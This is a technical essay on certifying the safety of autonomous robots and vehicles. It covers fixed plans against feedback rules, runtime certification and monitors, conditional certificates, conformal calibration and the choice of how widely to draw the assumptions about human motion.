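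Let $W$ be the set of admitted worlds, and let $y(w)$ be the sensor data that the robot receives in world $w$. A fixed plan is safe everywhere if

$$\exists a \;\; \forall w \in W: \; a \text{ is safe in } w$$

A feedback policy $g$, which turns data into actions, is safe everywhere if

$$\exists g \;\; \forall w \in W: \; g(y(w)) \text{ is safe in } w$$

With a fixed plan, the engineer chooses the action before anyone has observed the world, whereas with a policy she chooses only a rule for selecting the action from the data. A fixed plan is a rule that ignores its data, so a safe rule exists whenever a safe fixed plan does. When the data distinguish worlds that call for different actions, a safe rule can exist even if no fixed plan is safe.

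In the sample-collecting errand, staff have closed either Room 15 or Room 16, and waiting is the only one of the three actions that is safe in both worlds. If the robot can read a register that correctly shows which room is closed, there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ possible rules, because each of the two readings can lead to any of the three actions. Four of these rules are safe in both worlds, and one of those four always collects the sample. The engineer can check all nine before the hospital buys a robot.

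Both formulas contain "for all $w$ in $W$", so a proof of either is a worst-case bound. In this errand, the robot gets stuck because it must fix one action for both worlds. Once it can choose its action based on the register reading, having to cover both worlds no longer stops it. But a rule can use only the information in the data. If the register gave the same reading in both worlds, the robot would again need one action that is safe in both, and would have to wait.

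### A trolley that drifts off its line

The difference is larger when errors build up over time. Suppose the hospital robot pushes a linen trolley that tends to swing away from its intended line. Let $x_k$ be the sideways deviation after $k$ steps, in tenths of a metre, $u_k$ the steering correction and $d_k$ a disturbance from the floor or the wheels. As an illustration, let

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + d_k, \qquad x_0 = 0, \qquad |d_k| \le 1$$

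The trolley must stay within 5 units, or half a metre, of its line.

Under a fixed schedule, the engineer sets all the corrections before the run. These corrections can shift the trolley's expected position, but they can't reduce the uncertainty about it, because they don't depend on the disturbances that occur. The uncertainty radius therefore follows $r_{k+1} = 1.2\,r_k + 1$. At step four, the possible positions span $2 \times 5.37 = 10.7$ units, but the limits are only 10 units apart, so no schedule can guarantee that the trolley stays within them.

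The robot now measures the deviation exactly at every step and steers by the rule $u_k = -1.2\,x_k$. Substituting this rule into the equation gives $x_{k+1} = d_k$, so the deviation never exceeds 1. This one-line proof covers every sequence of disturbances, even one chosen to cause trouble, for a run of any length. The engineer doesn't know the corrections in advance, because they depend on the disturbances. If the first disturbance is 0.7, the next correction will be −0.84, and if it is −0.3, the correction will be 0.36.

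| Step | Fixed schedule | Measuring at every step | Measuring at every third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.64 | 1 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 (over the limit) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.44 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 9.93 | 1 | 3.64 |

The last column shows how recent the robot's data must be. The robot corrects for what it measured and then steers straight ahead until the next measurement. Measuring every third step is enough, but if the robot measures only every fourth step, the deviation could reach 5.37.

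The engineer can also use the calculation to find how strong the steering must be. With a measurement at every step, the rule may require a correction of up to 1.2. If the steering could correct by only 1.1, a constant disturbance of 1 would push the trolley past the limit at step 14. She can check in the workshop whether the steering is strong enough. The calculation also assumes exact measurements, which are harder to ensure. An error of up to 0.5 in each measurement would raise the bound from 1 to 1.6.

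### The same growth in a simulated drone

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) give an example in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. They train a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead from the latest measured state, carries out the first step, then measures and plans again. They use the network because it computes commands much faster. They treat the difference between its commands and the controller's as a disturbance of limited size, and design the controller to tolerate it.

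One of their examples is a simulated drone that moves only up and down. Its height may vary over a range of 60 m and its velocity over a range of 50 m/s. The network's thrust command may be wrong by up to 3 newtons. At each planning step of 0.05 seconds, existing uncertainty can grow by a factor of 1.05, and the thrust error and outside disturbances can add another 0.151. After 29 steps the radius is therefore

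$$0.151 \times \frac{1.05^{29}-1}{0.05} \approx 9.41$$

The planner has to keep its predicted path this far inside every limit. That removes about 31% of the permitted heights and 37% of the permitted velocities at the end of the plan. For a 50-step plan, the same formula gives a radius of about 30 at the last step, which would leave no permitted velocities.

The planner calculates the 9.4 as if nothing would correct the drone's path during the next 29 steps, although it will measure and plan again after the first. The drone does not actually stray that far, because feedback keeps the flight under control. In 100 simulated flights of 15 seconds each, it never left its limits. However, the prediction without feedback still determines how much room the planner gives up.

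Alsmeier and colleagues point out that building a feedback rule into the prediction could keep the radius bounded but doesn't guarantee it. For example, with the weak rule $u_k = -0.1\,x_k$, the trolley's deviation still grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, and the trolley can break its limit at step five.

Their guarantee for the neural network comes before deployment and requires a training example close to every state that the system might reach. The drone, with two state variables, needed 1.2 million examples, and a simulated chemical reactor with four needed 6.4 million. At a fixed spacing, the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method in this form is impractical for a robot that steers by camera images. The required spacing also depends on how sharply the controller's output can change between nearby states. For the reactor, they estimated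 the maximum rate of change numerically from 10,000 points. If the true maximum lies between those points, the examples are too far apart and the guarantee may fail.

### Moving the calculations into operation

Conventional certification treats a system as fixed and expects engineers to anticipate everything that could happen to it. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) suggested that a computer could do some of this work while the system is running, provided that the work consisted of automated calculations and not human judgements. Engineers would still analyse the underlying models at design time.

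In Rushby's example, a piece of software must follow a certain protocol when it uses a critical resource. Engineers can verify beforehand that the software always follows the protocol, or they can use a model of the protocol to generate a runtime monitor that blocks any interaction that breaks it. Rushby considers the methods for generating such a monitor as trustworthy as those for verifying the software.

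He also distinguishes fixed schedules from feedback. In simple cases, a controller can follow steps worked out in advance, but in harder ones it needs "a strategy that reacts to the environment". Finding one is like solving a game in which the controller must have a winning reply to every move the environment can make. The search can be enormous, but at run time the computer only has to consider the states reachable from the present one. On the ward with ten yes-or-no features, a robot that has observed eight of them has only four of the 1,024 worlds left to plan for.

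A year later, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, gave the prior part of the work a precise form:

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n,\; S \;\vdash\; R$$

This means that the requirement $R$ follows from the design $S$ and the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$. Engineers prove it before the system is used, and monitors check the assumptions during operation. For the hospital robot, $R$ might be that the robot never enters a closed room, and $S$ might be the rule about the door register. The assumptions would be that the register is correct and that staff update it before each procedure begins.

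Rushby wanted runtime methods to supplement certification before deployment, not replace it. He thought the traditional methods worked well enough that accidents rarely happened under conditions engineers had foreseen, and he wanted monitors mainly for unforeseen conditions.

Some assumptions can't be monitored. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly because its autopilot was acting on essentially random data. The unit supplying the data had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, and its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. Rushby notes that it isn't always feasible to detect a faulty component, so nobody could have monitored this assumption directly. Similarly, the hospital robot can check that the register is online and when the entry for Room 15 last changed, but not whether a nurse forgot to record a procedure.

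Whether a requirement can be monitored also depends on its wording. A monitor can detect that something bad has happened, but it can never rule out that something good will happen later. "Visit Room 18 at some point" is therefore impossible to monitor, but adding a deadline, as in "visit Room 18 before 15:00", makes it easy.

### One certificate with several permissions

Schneider and colleagues put a similar division into practice with their ConSerts. A single conditional certificate of this kind can grant different permissions under different conditions. One for the hospital robot might look like this:

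| What the robot finds | What the certificate permits |
|---|---|
| Scanner working, register online and listing the room as open | Drive in the corridors and enter the room |
| Scanner working, register offline or listing the room as closed | Drive in the corridors and stay out of the room |
| Scanner faulty | Stop and call a nurse |

Safety experts write and review every row before delivery, and the robot only determines which row applies. The experts therefore do the hardest part, working out why a condition justifies a permission, which takes creativity and experience.

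Conditional certificates also save work when machines from different makers have to cooperate. If hospitals use 20 models of robot with 30 kinds of door register, there are 600 combinations to approve. If each maker instead states what its product needs and guarantees, 50 certificates are enough, as long as all the makers express their conditions in the same terms.

The time the machine has for the check depends on the job. A farmer can park a tractor while it evaluates the certificate of a newly attached baler, but two self-driving cars that meet at a crossroads have to do the check while moving.

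### Evidence attached to each action

A runtime monitor for a door register can be a few lines of code. A monitor that has to recognise obstacles in camera images needs much more code, which engineers would also have to certify. In *Certified Control*, a 2020 MIT proposal for self-driving cars, Chow, Richmond and colleagues try to avoid that extra certification.

They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when there is real danger, and keeps the car safe across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't meet all three requirements. Snow, for example, produces scattered reflections in a laser scan. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the readings come from something close, it will miss a motorcycle that produces fewer. If it reacts to fewer readings, it will brake for snowflakes. To tell snow from a motorcycle, it would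 need perception software too complex to verify.

Their solution relies on answers usually being easier to check than to find. The main controller, which may contain any amount of machine learning, proposes an action and has to supply evidence that the action is safe. It puts the action and a selection of sensor readings into a certificate. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any. A small monitor then checks the certificate and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence is insufficient.

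In the snow example, the controller leaves out the reflections from snowflakes. The monitor checks that the remaining readings cover the full width and height of the lane, are dense enough and come from beyond the stopping distance. Each reading shows that the laser beam travelled unobstructed to the point where it was reflected, so a dense enough set rules out any obstacle above a certain size, and the monitor does not need to recognize snow. Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car with confetti as snow, which shows that the scheme can run but is little evidence of how it would perform on real roads.

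In the hospital, the robot's planner would propose entering Room 15 and attach a certificate containing the register's signed entry and laser readings from the doorway. The monitor would check the signature, the room number, the age of the entry and the coverage of the readings. Engineers would have worked out months earlier what the certificate must contain and why passing the check makes the action safe.

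A proof is practical because the monitor is small. According to Chow and colleagues, verifying one operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines took some 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 years of work. Testing alone isn't a practical alternative for rare disasters. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers.

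*From bits to atoms* (2026), a safety survey, recommends the same kind of structure for physical agents in general. Large models would do the flexible reasoning, verified monitors would enforce hard constraints on them, and hardware would be the last barrier. The survey describes certification before deployment as insufficient "alone", which is compatible with everything Rushby and Chow propose.

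The operational layer of Bensalem and colleagues divides the work in much the same way:

| Scheme | Settled before the run | Checked during the run | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime certification (Rushby) | Proof that the requirement follows from the design and its assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold | Monitors generated from formal descriptions |
| Conditional certificates (Schneider and colleagues) | Reviewed safety argument and the permissions it supports | Which conditions are met | The machine, using its own checks and other components' guarantees |
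| Certified control (Chow and colleagues) | Form of the evidence and the argument that it is sufficient | Whether the evidence for each action passes | A small verified monitor |
| Operational layer (Bensalem and colleagues) | The ODD and the rule that compares an estimate with it | Whether the estimated world state lies in the ODD | The layer's monitor and guardrail |

### What approvers settle before delivery

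In practice, aviation approval follows the same division. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* cites the US rules for type certification, under which the Federal Aviation Administration assesses a particular aircraft design against airworthiness requirements. Whether an aircraft of that type may take off on a given day depends also on the weather and on which components are working. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both of its fuel-control computers had known faults, but the aircraft still met the minimum requirements for departure. The people who checked the aircraft that day applied requirements that others had written in advance.

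Rules and standards for automated machines are at different stages in October 2026:

| Document | Status | Before delivery | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not yet in force | Safety case, audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests | The vehicle responds when it reaches the limits of its ODD; the manufacturer monitors and reports |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, including foreseeable changes in self-evolving behaviour | An autonomous mobile machine works in a guarded zone or detects people and obstacles |
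| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard; third edition published in 2023 | Safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence | Data from use test the claims |
| ISO 34503 | Voluntary standard; published in 2023 | Common terms for describing an ODD | No monitoring duty of its own |

The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled its vote on the driving regulation for June 2026. A new UN regulation enters into force at least six months after formal notification, so this one can't bind manufacturers before the end of the year. The regulation and ISO 34503 both concern road vehicles. A delivery robot sold to a European hospital would normally come under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older Machinery Directive in January 2027.

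None of these documents requires an approver to know the world state of a future run. ISO 34503 only supplies vocabulary and is not a basis for approval. The other documents do not treat approval before delivery as final.

An approver still has to state exactly what she has approved. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* objects to labels such as "indoor operation" because they omit the payload, the tools, the distance to people and other things that affect the risk. Evidence from one gripper or payload doesn't automatically apply to another. A proof can show which conditions an approval covers, as in the trolley example. If a different trolley multiplies the deviation by $c$ instead of 1.2, the rule $u_k = -1.2\,x_k$ changes that factor to $c - 1.2$, and the trolley stays within 5 units for any $c$ between 0.4 and 2. The approval could state this range, and staff could test a new trolley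 against it before the robot pushes the trolley.

Under the same framework, software may allow a task, restrict it, refuse it or pass it to a person, and must keep monitoring the assumptions behind its decision. For instance, a robot tested in an empty room might have to slow down near people.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

Bensalem and colleagues already accept most of this argument. They call the ODD a "certified subset" of the possible world states, and their operational check is a fixed rule. The speed limit they set for a dim corridor amounts to a row in a conditional certificate. The contracts between their layers are conditional claims with probabilities. Anyone can write such a contract before a run, but they need some basis for its probability.

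The proof about information sets concerns the verdict on a particular afternoon, so it doesn't count against a rule either. Whether a rule gives the correct verdict in every admitted world doesn't depend on the afternoon. Proving that it does requires a model of the ward and the sensors, but no data from the run.

Two disagreements remain. According to Desideratum 2, certifying in advance requires either assuming the world state or blocking useful action. The rule for Room 15 is a counterexample as long as the register can be trusted. Under Desideratum 3, certifying motion in advance amounts to either a simulation or an overly conservative worst-case envelope. The proof for the trolley is a counterexample here, because it covers every permitted disturbance, which a simulation would not, and uses only a fifth of the available room. Bensalem and colleagues could correctly answer that someone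 still has to check during the run that disturbances stay below 1. That makes the certificate conditional, but their own contracts are conditional too.

The remaining disagreement is about the word "certificate". Rushby defines certification as a judgement that deploying a particular system in a particular context poses no unacceptable risk. On this definition, a hospital needs certification before the robot arrives, and the yes or no at the door of Room 15 is part of normal operation. Rushby called the name "runtime certification" somewhat provocative. For Bensalem and colleagues, the answer at the door is the only valid certificate of operational safety. Chow and colleagues use the word for a new package of evidence that the controller assembles for each action. This is close to Bensalem's timing, but the argument that this evidence is sufficient is made at the design stage.

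A hospital can trust a robot's verdict of "open" only as far as it can trust the earlier argument that the software reports "open" only when the room is open. One robot might have a proven rule but no working connection to the register. It gets no verdict for Room 15, so it stays safely outside. Another robot might run software that nobody has analysed, which reports "open". This verdict is based on fresh sensor data, as Desideratum 2 requires, but nobody has any reason to believe it.

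## How wide to draw the set of admitted worlds

Every proof about the hospital robot covers a stated set of worlds, which an engineer has to choose. If she admits more worlds, the proof covers more kinds of surprise, but the robot may do less. She could measure how hard the floor and wheels push the linen trolley off its line, but she can't measure how fast the fastest visitor will ever come down the corridor. She has to pick a speed limit for the proof and accept that some people may exceed it.

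### Four limits on walking speed

By the earlier separation formula, each extra 0.1 m/s of assumed walking speed adds 7 cm to the distance the robot needs at 1.5 m/s. The table compares four limits. The shares of people who exceed them are illustrative. The last two columns describe the robot passing someone in the middle of the corridor with a gap of 0.75 m.

| Assumed top speed of people | Separation needed at 1.5 m/s | People who exceed it | Permitted speed when passing | Time to cover 3 m while passing |
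|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m | 75% | 0.95 m/s | 3.2 s |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m | 40% | 0.71 m/s | 4.2 s |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.8 m | 5% | 0.52 m/s | 5.7 s |
| 2.5 m/s | 2.4 m | 0.5% | 0.23 m/s | 12.9 s |

Towards the bottom of the table, the robot loses far more time for each additional person covered. Over 1,000 encounters, raising the limit on a person's assumed speed from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s covers 350 more people and adds about 3 seconds of delay for each. Raising it from 1.6 to 2.5 m/s covers only 45 more people and adds two hours in total, or about 160 seconds for each. With a limit of 3.75 m/s, the robot couldn't pass anyone at this distance, because a person moving that fast could cross the gap before the robot began to brake.

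The shares are upper limits on the risk of a collision, not estimates of it, because a fast walker is in danger only if they head for the robot when it has no distance to spare. Even then, a wide set helps people who move faster than it allows. Suppose someone runs at the robot at 2.5 m/s, starting from the separation the engineer chose. If the engineer planned for 1.6 m/s, the robot has slowed to about 0.67 m/s when they meet, compared with about 1.16 m/s if the engineer planned for 0.8 m/s.

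An engineer could avoid choosing by admitting everything physically possible, but that set grows quickly with time. *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car whose tyres allow it to accelerate or brake at 8 m/s², but whose driver never exceeds 2 m/s². Two seconds ahead, the car's position is uncertain by 16 m in either direction under the physical limit, compared with 4 m under the driver's. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) describes the same difficulty with Volvo's City Safety, a successful collision-avoidance system based on reachable sets, which contain all the states a vehicle or person could reach. At high speed, the vehicle's own reachable set becomes so large that the system would interfere too often.

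### Trusting a model less when a person departs from it

The engineer can use different widths for different people. A robot that sees someone walking steadily towards the lift can plan for a narrow range of movements, and widen the range if the person does something else. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for doing this.

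Their model gives each possible step $u$ from position $x$ a score $Q(x,u)$, which is higher the more directly the step leads to the person's presumed goal. The probability of the step is

$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, all steps are equally likely, and if it is large, the person almost always takes the most direct one. Cognitive scientists call $\beta$ the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, since somebody who walks around a puddle that the robot can't see is acting rationally, but their steps don't fit the model.

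The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After observing a step, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

A small version has two values of $\beta$ and four directions. The high value gives a step towards the lift a probability of 97% and a step in each other direction 1%. The low value gives every direction 25%. The robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely.

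| What the person has done | Probability of the high value | Predicted chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 13% |
| Three steps towards the lift | 98% | 1.4% |
| Then one step to the left | 70% | 8% |
| Then a second step to the left | 9% | 23% |

A long record of good predictions makes the robot slow to revise its probabilities. After ten steps towards the lift, it would take five steps to the left to make the high value the less likely one. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards each other between observations, so that old steps count for less.

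The planner rejects any point on the robot's path where the chance of a collision is more than 1%. It combines a worst-case limit on how far the robot can stray from its planned path with predicted probabilities for the person's position.

To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying past each one. The quadcopter used inferred confidence, a fixed high value ($\beta = 10$) or a fixed low value ($\beta = 0.05$). When people walked straight to a goal the software had been given, the three versions performed about equally well. In another set of walks, people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the software's map. With inferred confidence, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. In the third set, people walked to two goals the software had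 been given and then to one it had not. All three versions kept similar distances, but inferred confidence saved several seconds.

These results show that adjusting the width can improve safety and speed together, at least in a small room with one person. They don't confirm that the planner's 1% setting limits the actual collision risk to 1%. Fisac and colleagues report distances and times but no collision rate, and the recorded people couldn't react to the quadcopter. The planner also takes the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. If a path had ten independent moments with a 1% risk each, the total risk would be 9.6%, but the planner would compute 1%. The researchers acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

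### Leaving out the unlikely movements

Probabilities of this kind are only as accurate as the model that produces them. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) use the probabilities only to decide which movements to admit. They discard every movement with a probability below a threshold $\delta$, treat the rest as equally possible and compute everywhere the person could reach by any sequence of them. The set of admitted movements changes with the prediction. With a threshold of 5%, the robot in the last table would ignore a step to the left after the person's three steps towards the lift, when its probability is 1.4%, but would admit another once she had stepped left, when the probability is 8%.

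In Bansal and colleagues' main test, the software predicted that a person would walk to one of two goals, but she walked straight between them to a third. A robot that relied on the full probabilities gave too little weight to the space in front of her, and in simulation it collided with her. With the threshold, the software counted walking straight ahead as likely enough to admit, and the robot went around her safely. A robot that avoided everywhere she could go would also have been safe, but it would have needed far more room. Bansal and colleagues repeated the test with a real wheeled robot and a human participant.

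They also state that the set is large enough if every movement that is likely for this person also counts as likely under the robot's current belief. The set then contains every place she can reach by movements that are likely for her. The robot's exact probabilities can be wrong, as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold.

The threshold applies to the probability of a movement at a single step, so it isn't a failure rate. Suppose the steps are independent, the threshold is 5%, and a person makes a certain movement with a probability of 4% at each step. The robot leaves that movement out of the set every time, yet there is a 56% chance that she makes it at least once in 20 steps. A movement with a probability of 10% stays in the set, and so do the places she could reach only by making it five times in a row, although the chance of that is one in 100,000.

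The same mathematics shows how long the robot may have to wait before it can narrow its set. In one example, a person either walks nearly straight or wanders at random, and the robot initially assigns only a 10% probability to her walking straight. If she does walk straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to raise that probability to 90%. It takes longest if she keeps veering by about 15 degrees, because that motion fits both explanations almost equally well. The hospital robot covers almost 17 m in 11.2 seconds, so it could pass her before it has enough evidence to treat her as predictable.

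### Computing the sets in advance

Reachable sets take a long time to compute, and a robot needs a new one each time its confidence changes. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do the computation beforehand by training a neural network on the sets for every level of confidence between a minimum and full trust. During operation, their car only looks up the set it needs, which took 0.0037 seconds on average. The computation has 14 dimensions, whereas traditional grid-based methods are usually limited to six.

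They tested it on two recorded traffic scenes in which a widely used prediction model fails. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane, and in the other, a driver ignores a stop sign. The automated car approaches at 21 m/s.

| Scene | Distance to the stop line when the car detects the danger, with adjusted confidence | With the unadjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.46 m | 10.49 m |
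| Ignored stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.83 m |

Even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², the car needs about 22 m to stop. It therefore crashed in both scenes with the unadjusted prediction, but stopped comfortably before the line with adjusted confidence.

The success depends on two chosen numbers. The first is the lowest permitted confidence, 0.03, which makes the predicted spread of the driver's actions almost six times as wide. Nakamura and Bansal tuned it by hand until the car behaved safely in these two scenes without being too cautious, so the scenes aren't an independent test of it. The second is the share of the predicted range that the set covers, which is the central 7.5% for each control. After the widening, this is about 41% of the original prediction. Because the computation lets the driver combine the admitted actions in any order for three seconds, a small share can still give a large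 set, and neither number translates into a probability of a crash.

### Learning the width from past movements

Zhou and colleagues do without a model of the other driver's intentions. Their software records how sharply the other vehicle has accelerated, braked and turned so far, and draws the smallest set of a given shape around those actions. It then assumes that the driver will stay within that set. They ran 300 simulations in which a small car had to reach a target while avoiding another, planning ten steps ahead:

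| Movements that the planner admits | Runs without a collision | Collision-free runs that reached the target in time |
|---|---|---|
| Those observed so far | 100% | 100% |
| All that are physically possible | 98.3% | 65.1% |
| Only constant velocity | 40.3% | 100% |

The middle row is a rare measurement of the harm a worst-case set can cause. The few collisions in that row were with the edge of the driving area, because the set of positions the other car might reach left too little room elsewhere. They disappeared when the planner looked only eight steps ahead, since the set had less time to grow.

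The perfect score in the first row comes from 300 runs, which by the earlier calculation support only the claim that the collision rate in this simulation is at most 1%. Zhou and colleagues say that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety, because it predicts future behaviour from past behaviour. If the other vehicle has so far kept a constant velocity, the learned set shrinks to a single prediction. Similarly, if someone in the hospital has been standing still to read a notice, the robot would have no data showing that she can move. Once she moves, the software needs only one time step to respond, but by then the robot may already be too close. The engineer could prevent this by setting a minimum width for the set, but the engineer would again have to choose that width.

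*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) continues this approach by learning reachable sets while the vehicle drives. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses special hardware to speed up the kind of updating that Fisac and colleagues introduced.

### How many records a risk level needs

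Conformal calibration, introduced earlier for prediction errors, can also tie the width to a stated risk. If the engineer has recorded the top speeds of $n$ people on the ward and wants a limit that the next person will exceed with a probability of at most $\alpha$, she takes the speed in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the slowest. If the next person comes from the same source as the recorded ones, he is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The chance that he is the fastest of all is therefore $1/(n+1)$. With 99 records and a target of 5%, the engineer takes the 95th speed, and with a target of 1% she takes the 99th, the highest she has. For any smaller risk, the formula asks for a position beyond the end of her list.

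| Records | Smallest risk they support | Time to collect them at 40 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | Half a day |
| 99 | 1% | 2.5 days |
| 999 | 0.1% | 25 days |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 250 days |

Below this floor, the method can meet the target only by admitting every speed, and if speeds have no upper limit, the robot is never allowed to move near people. But nobody runs faster than about 13 m/s, so a robot that keeps almost 10 m away from everyone meets any risk target. In a busy corridor, a robot can rarely keep that distance.

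Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran into the same lower limit with software agents. Ray calibrated 23 automated judges, which decide whether to block an instruction, on 35 harmful examples. Each calibration used half of those examples, so the smallest risk it could support was slightly above 5%. At a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. At 10%, one judge let through 1% of the harmful instructions but still blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

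The 1% from 99 records is also a weaker claim than the 1% from 300 clean test runs, because it is an average over all the sets of 99 records that the engineer might have collected. In 37% of those sets, more than 1% of people would exceed the highest recorded speed. To be 95% confident, she could claim only about 3%, the same figure that 99 clean test runs would give.

#### Recent uses on robots

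Several groups now use conformal sets in place of worst-case ones. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) starts from a safety system for robot arms that checks each planned movement against everywhere a person's body could be. The paper keeps this check but replaces the worst-case region with one predicted from stereo images, which contains the person's joints with a chosen probability, so the guarantee now has a stated chance of failing. If a movement fails the check, the robot stays on the last one that passed.

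The method in *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) counts a missing or invalid required prediction as an infinite error during calibration, and in operation it responds to one by treating the whole plane as occupied. With 999 records and a target of 1%, the engineer sets her margin from the 990th smallest error, so ten failed predictions are enough to make it infinite. This is appropriate, because failures on 1% of people use up all the error that a 99% guarantee allows.

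The guarantee in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, like an average failure rate, doesn't apply to any particular scene. If 1% of the people on a ward are children who run, a 99% region can miss every one of them, and calibrating for children separately would take 99 records of children alone. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) objects that real recordings are often too scarce to divide into training, calibration and test data even once. It adds that calibration doesn't improve the underlying prediction. A poor predictor therefore gets a margin that is valid but wide. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) describes the alternatives to calibration as equally bad, since an overconfident model leads to collisions and an underconfident one keeps the robot from making progress.

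*CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, adjusts the margin during use because ordinary calibration isn't designed to follow errors that change over time. A simple rule with a target error rate of 10% would widen the margin by 9 cm whenever a person leaves the predicted region and narrow it by 1 cm whenever she stays inside. These changes balance when one prediction in ten is wrong. *CoCoNav* uses a more elaborate rule and obtains a limit on the long-run share of wrong predictions. This limit still allows many errors in a row on the day the ward changes, as long as errors are rare enough on other days.

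### Allowing for errors in the distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation puts the engineer's doubt about her records into a single number. She starts with the recorded distribution $\hat P$ and admits every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of it, called the radius. Then she looks for the action $a$ with the smallest expected loss $\ell$ under the least favourable of these distributions:

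$$\min_a \; \max_{Q:\; d(Q,\hat P)\le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\,[\ell(a,w)]$$

An engineer who sets the radius to zero certifies against an assumed world, and if she makes it large enough, she certifies against the worst case. These are the ends of a scale, and she can choose any radius in between, although Bensalem and colleagues present them as the two ways to avoid waiting for sensor data.

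Suppose the hospital wants at most 6% of people to exceed the assumed speed. If the engineer measures distance by total variation, the worst distribution adds $\rho$ to each share in the first table.

| Radius | Worst share above 1.6 m/s | Worst share above 2.5 m/s | Lowest limit in the table that satisfies the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 1.6 m/s |
| 3% | 8% | 3.5% | 2.5 m/s |
| 6% | 11% | 6.5% | None |

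A radius of 3% raises the limit from 1.6 to 2.5 m/s and more than doubles the time the robot takes to pass someone. Above 6%, no limit below the physical maximum would be enough, because total variation allows the extra people to move at any speed.

Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, multiplies the share of people whose behaviour changes by the size of the change. If 10% of people walk at 1.5 m/s, a radius of 0.01 m/s allows all of them to speed up to 1.6 m/s, but it would allow only 1% of people to speed up by 1 m/s. This suits a ward where everyone hurries a little more than last month, but is less suitable when a new group of visitors behaves quite differently.

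More records justify a smaller radius only to the extent that the uncertainty comes from having too few. How much to allow for future changes on the ward remains a judgement. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a similar idea to conformal regions. It uses a generative model to represent the new surroundings and widens the regions to allow for the difference between the model and reality. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists existing work on distributionally robust control for robots in crowds.

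### Who should choose the width

Each of these methods replaces the question of how wide the set should be with a question about some other number:

| Method | Number somebody has to choose | What the guarantee still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based prediction (Fisac and colleagues) | Acceptable collision probability | One of the robot's confidence levels describes the person well enough |
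| Likelihood threshold (Bansal and colleagues) | Threshold for each movement | The robot's belief separates likely from unlikely movements correctly |
| Precomputed sets (Nakamura and Bansal) | Lowest confidence and share of actions covered | The network's sets are accurate, and the driver stays within the widest one |
| Learned movements (Zhou and colleagues) | Shape of the set and how much history to use | The driver does nothing more extreme than before |
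| Conformal calibration | Risk level | The next person comes from the same source as the recorded ones |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | Radius and measure of distance | The true distribution lies within the radius |

In published work, the researchers who design the system usually choose the number. Fisac and colleagues wrote that "the designers or operators of the system" would have to decide what collision probability is acceptable, and used 1% in their demonstration. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) likewise requires the user to supply a risk threshold and a confidence level.

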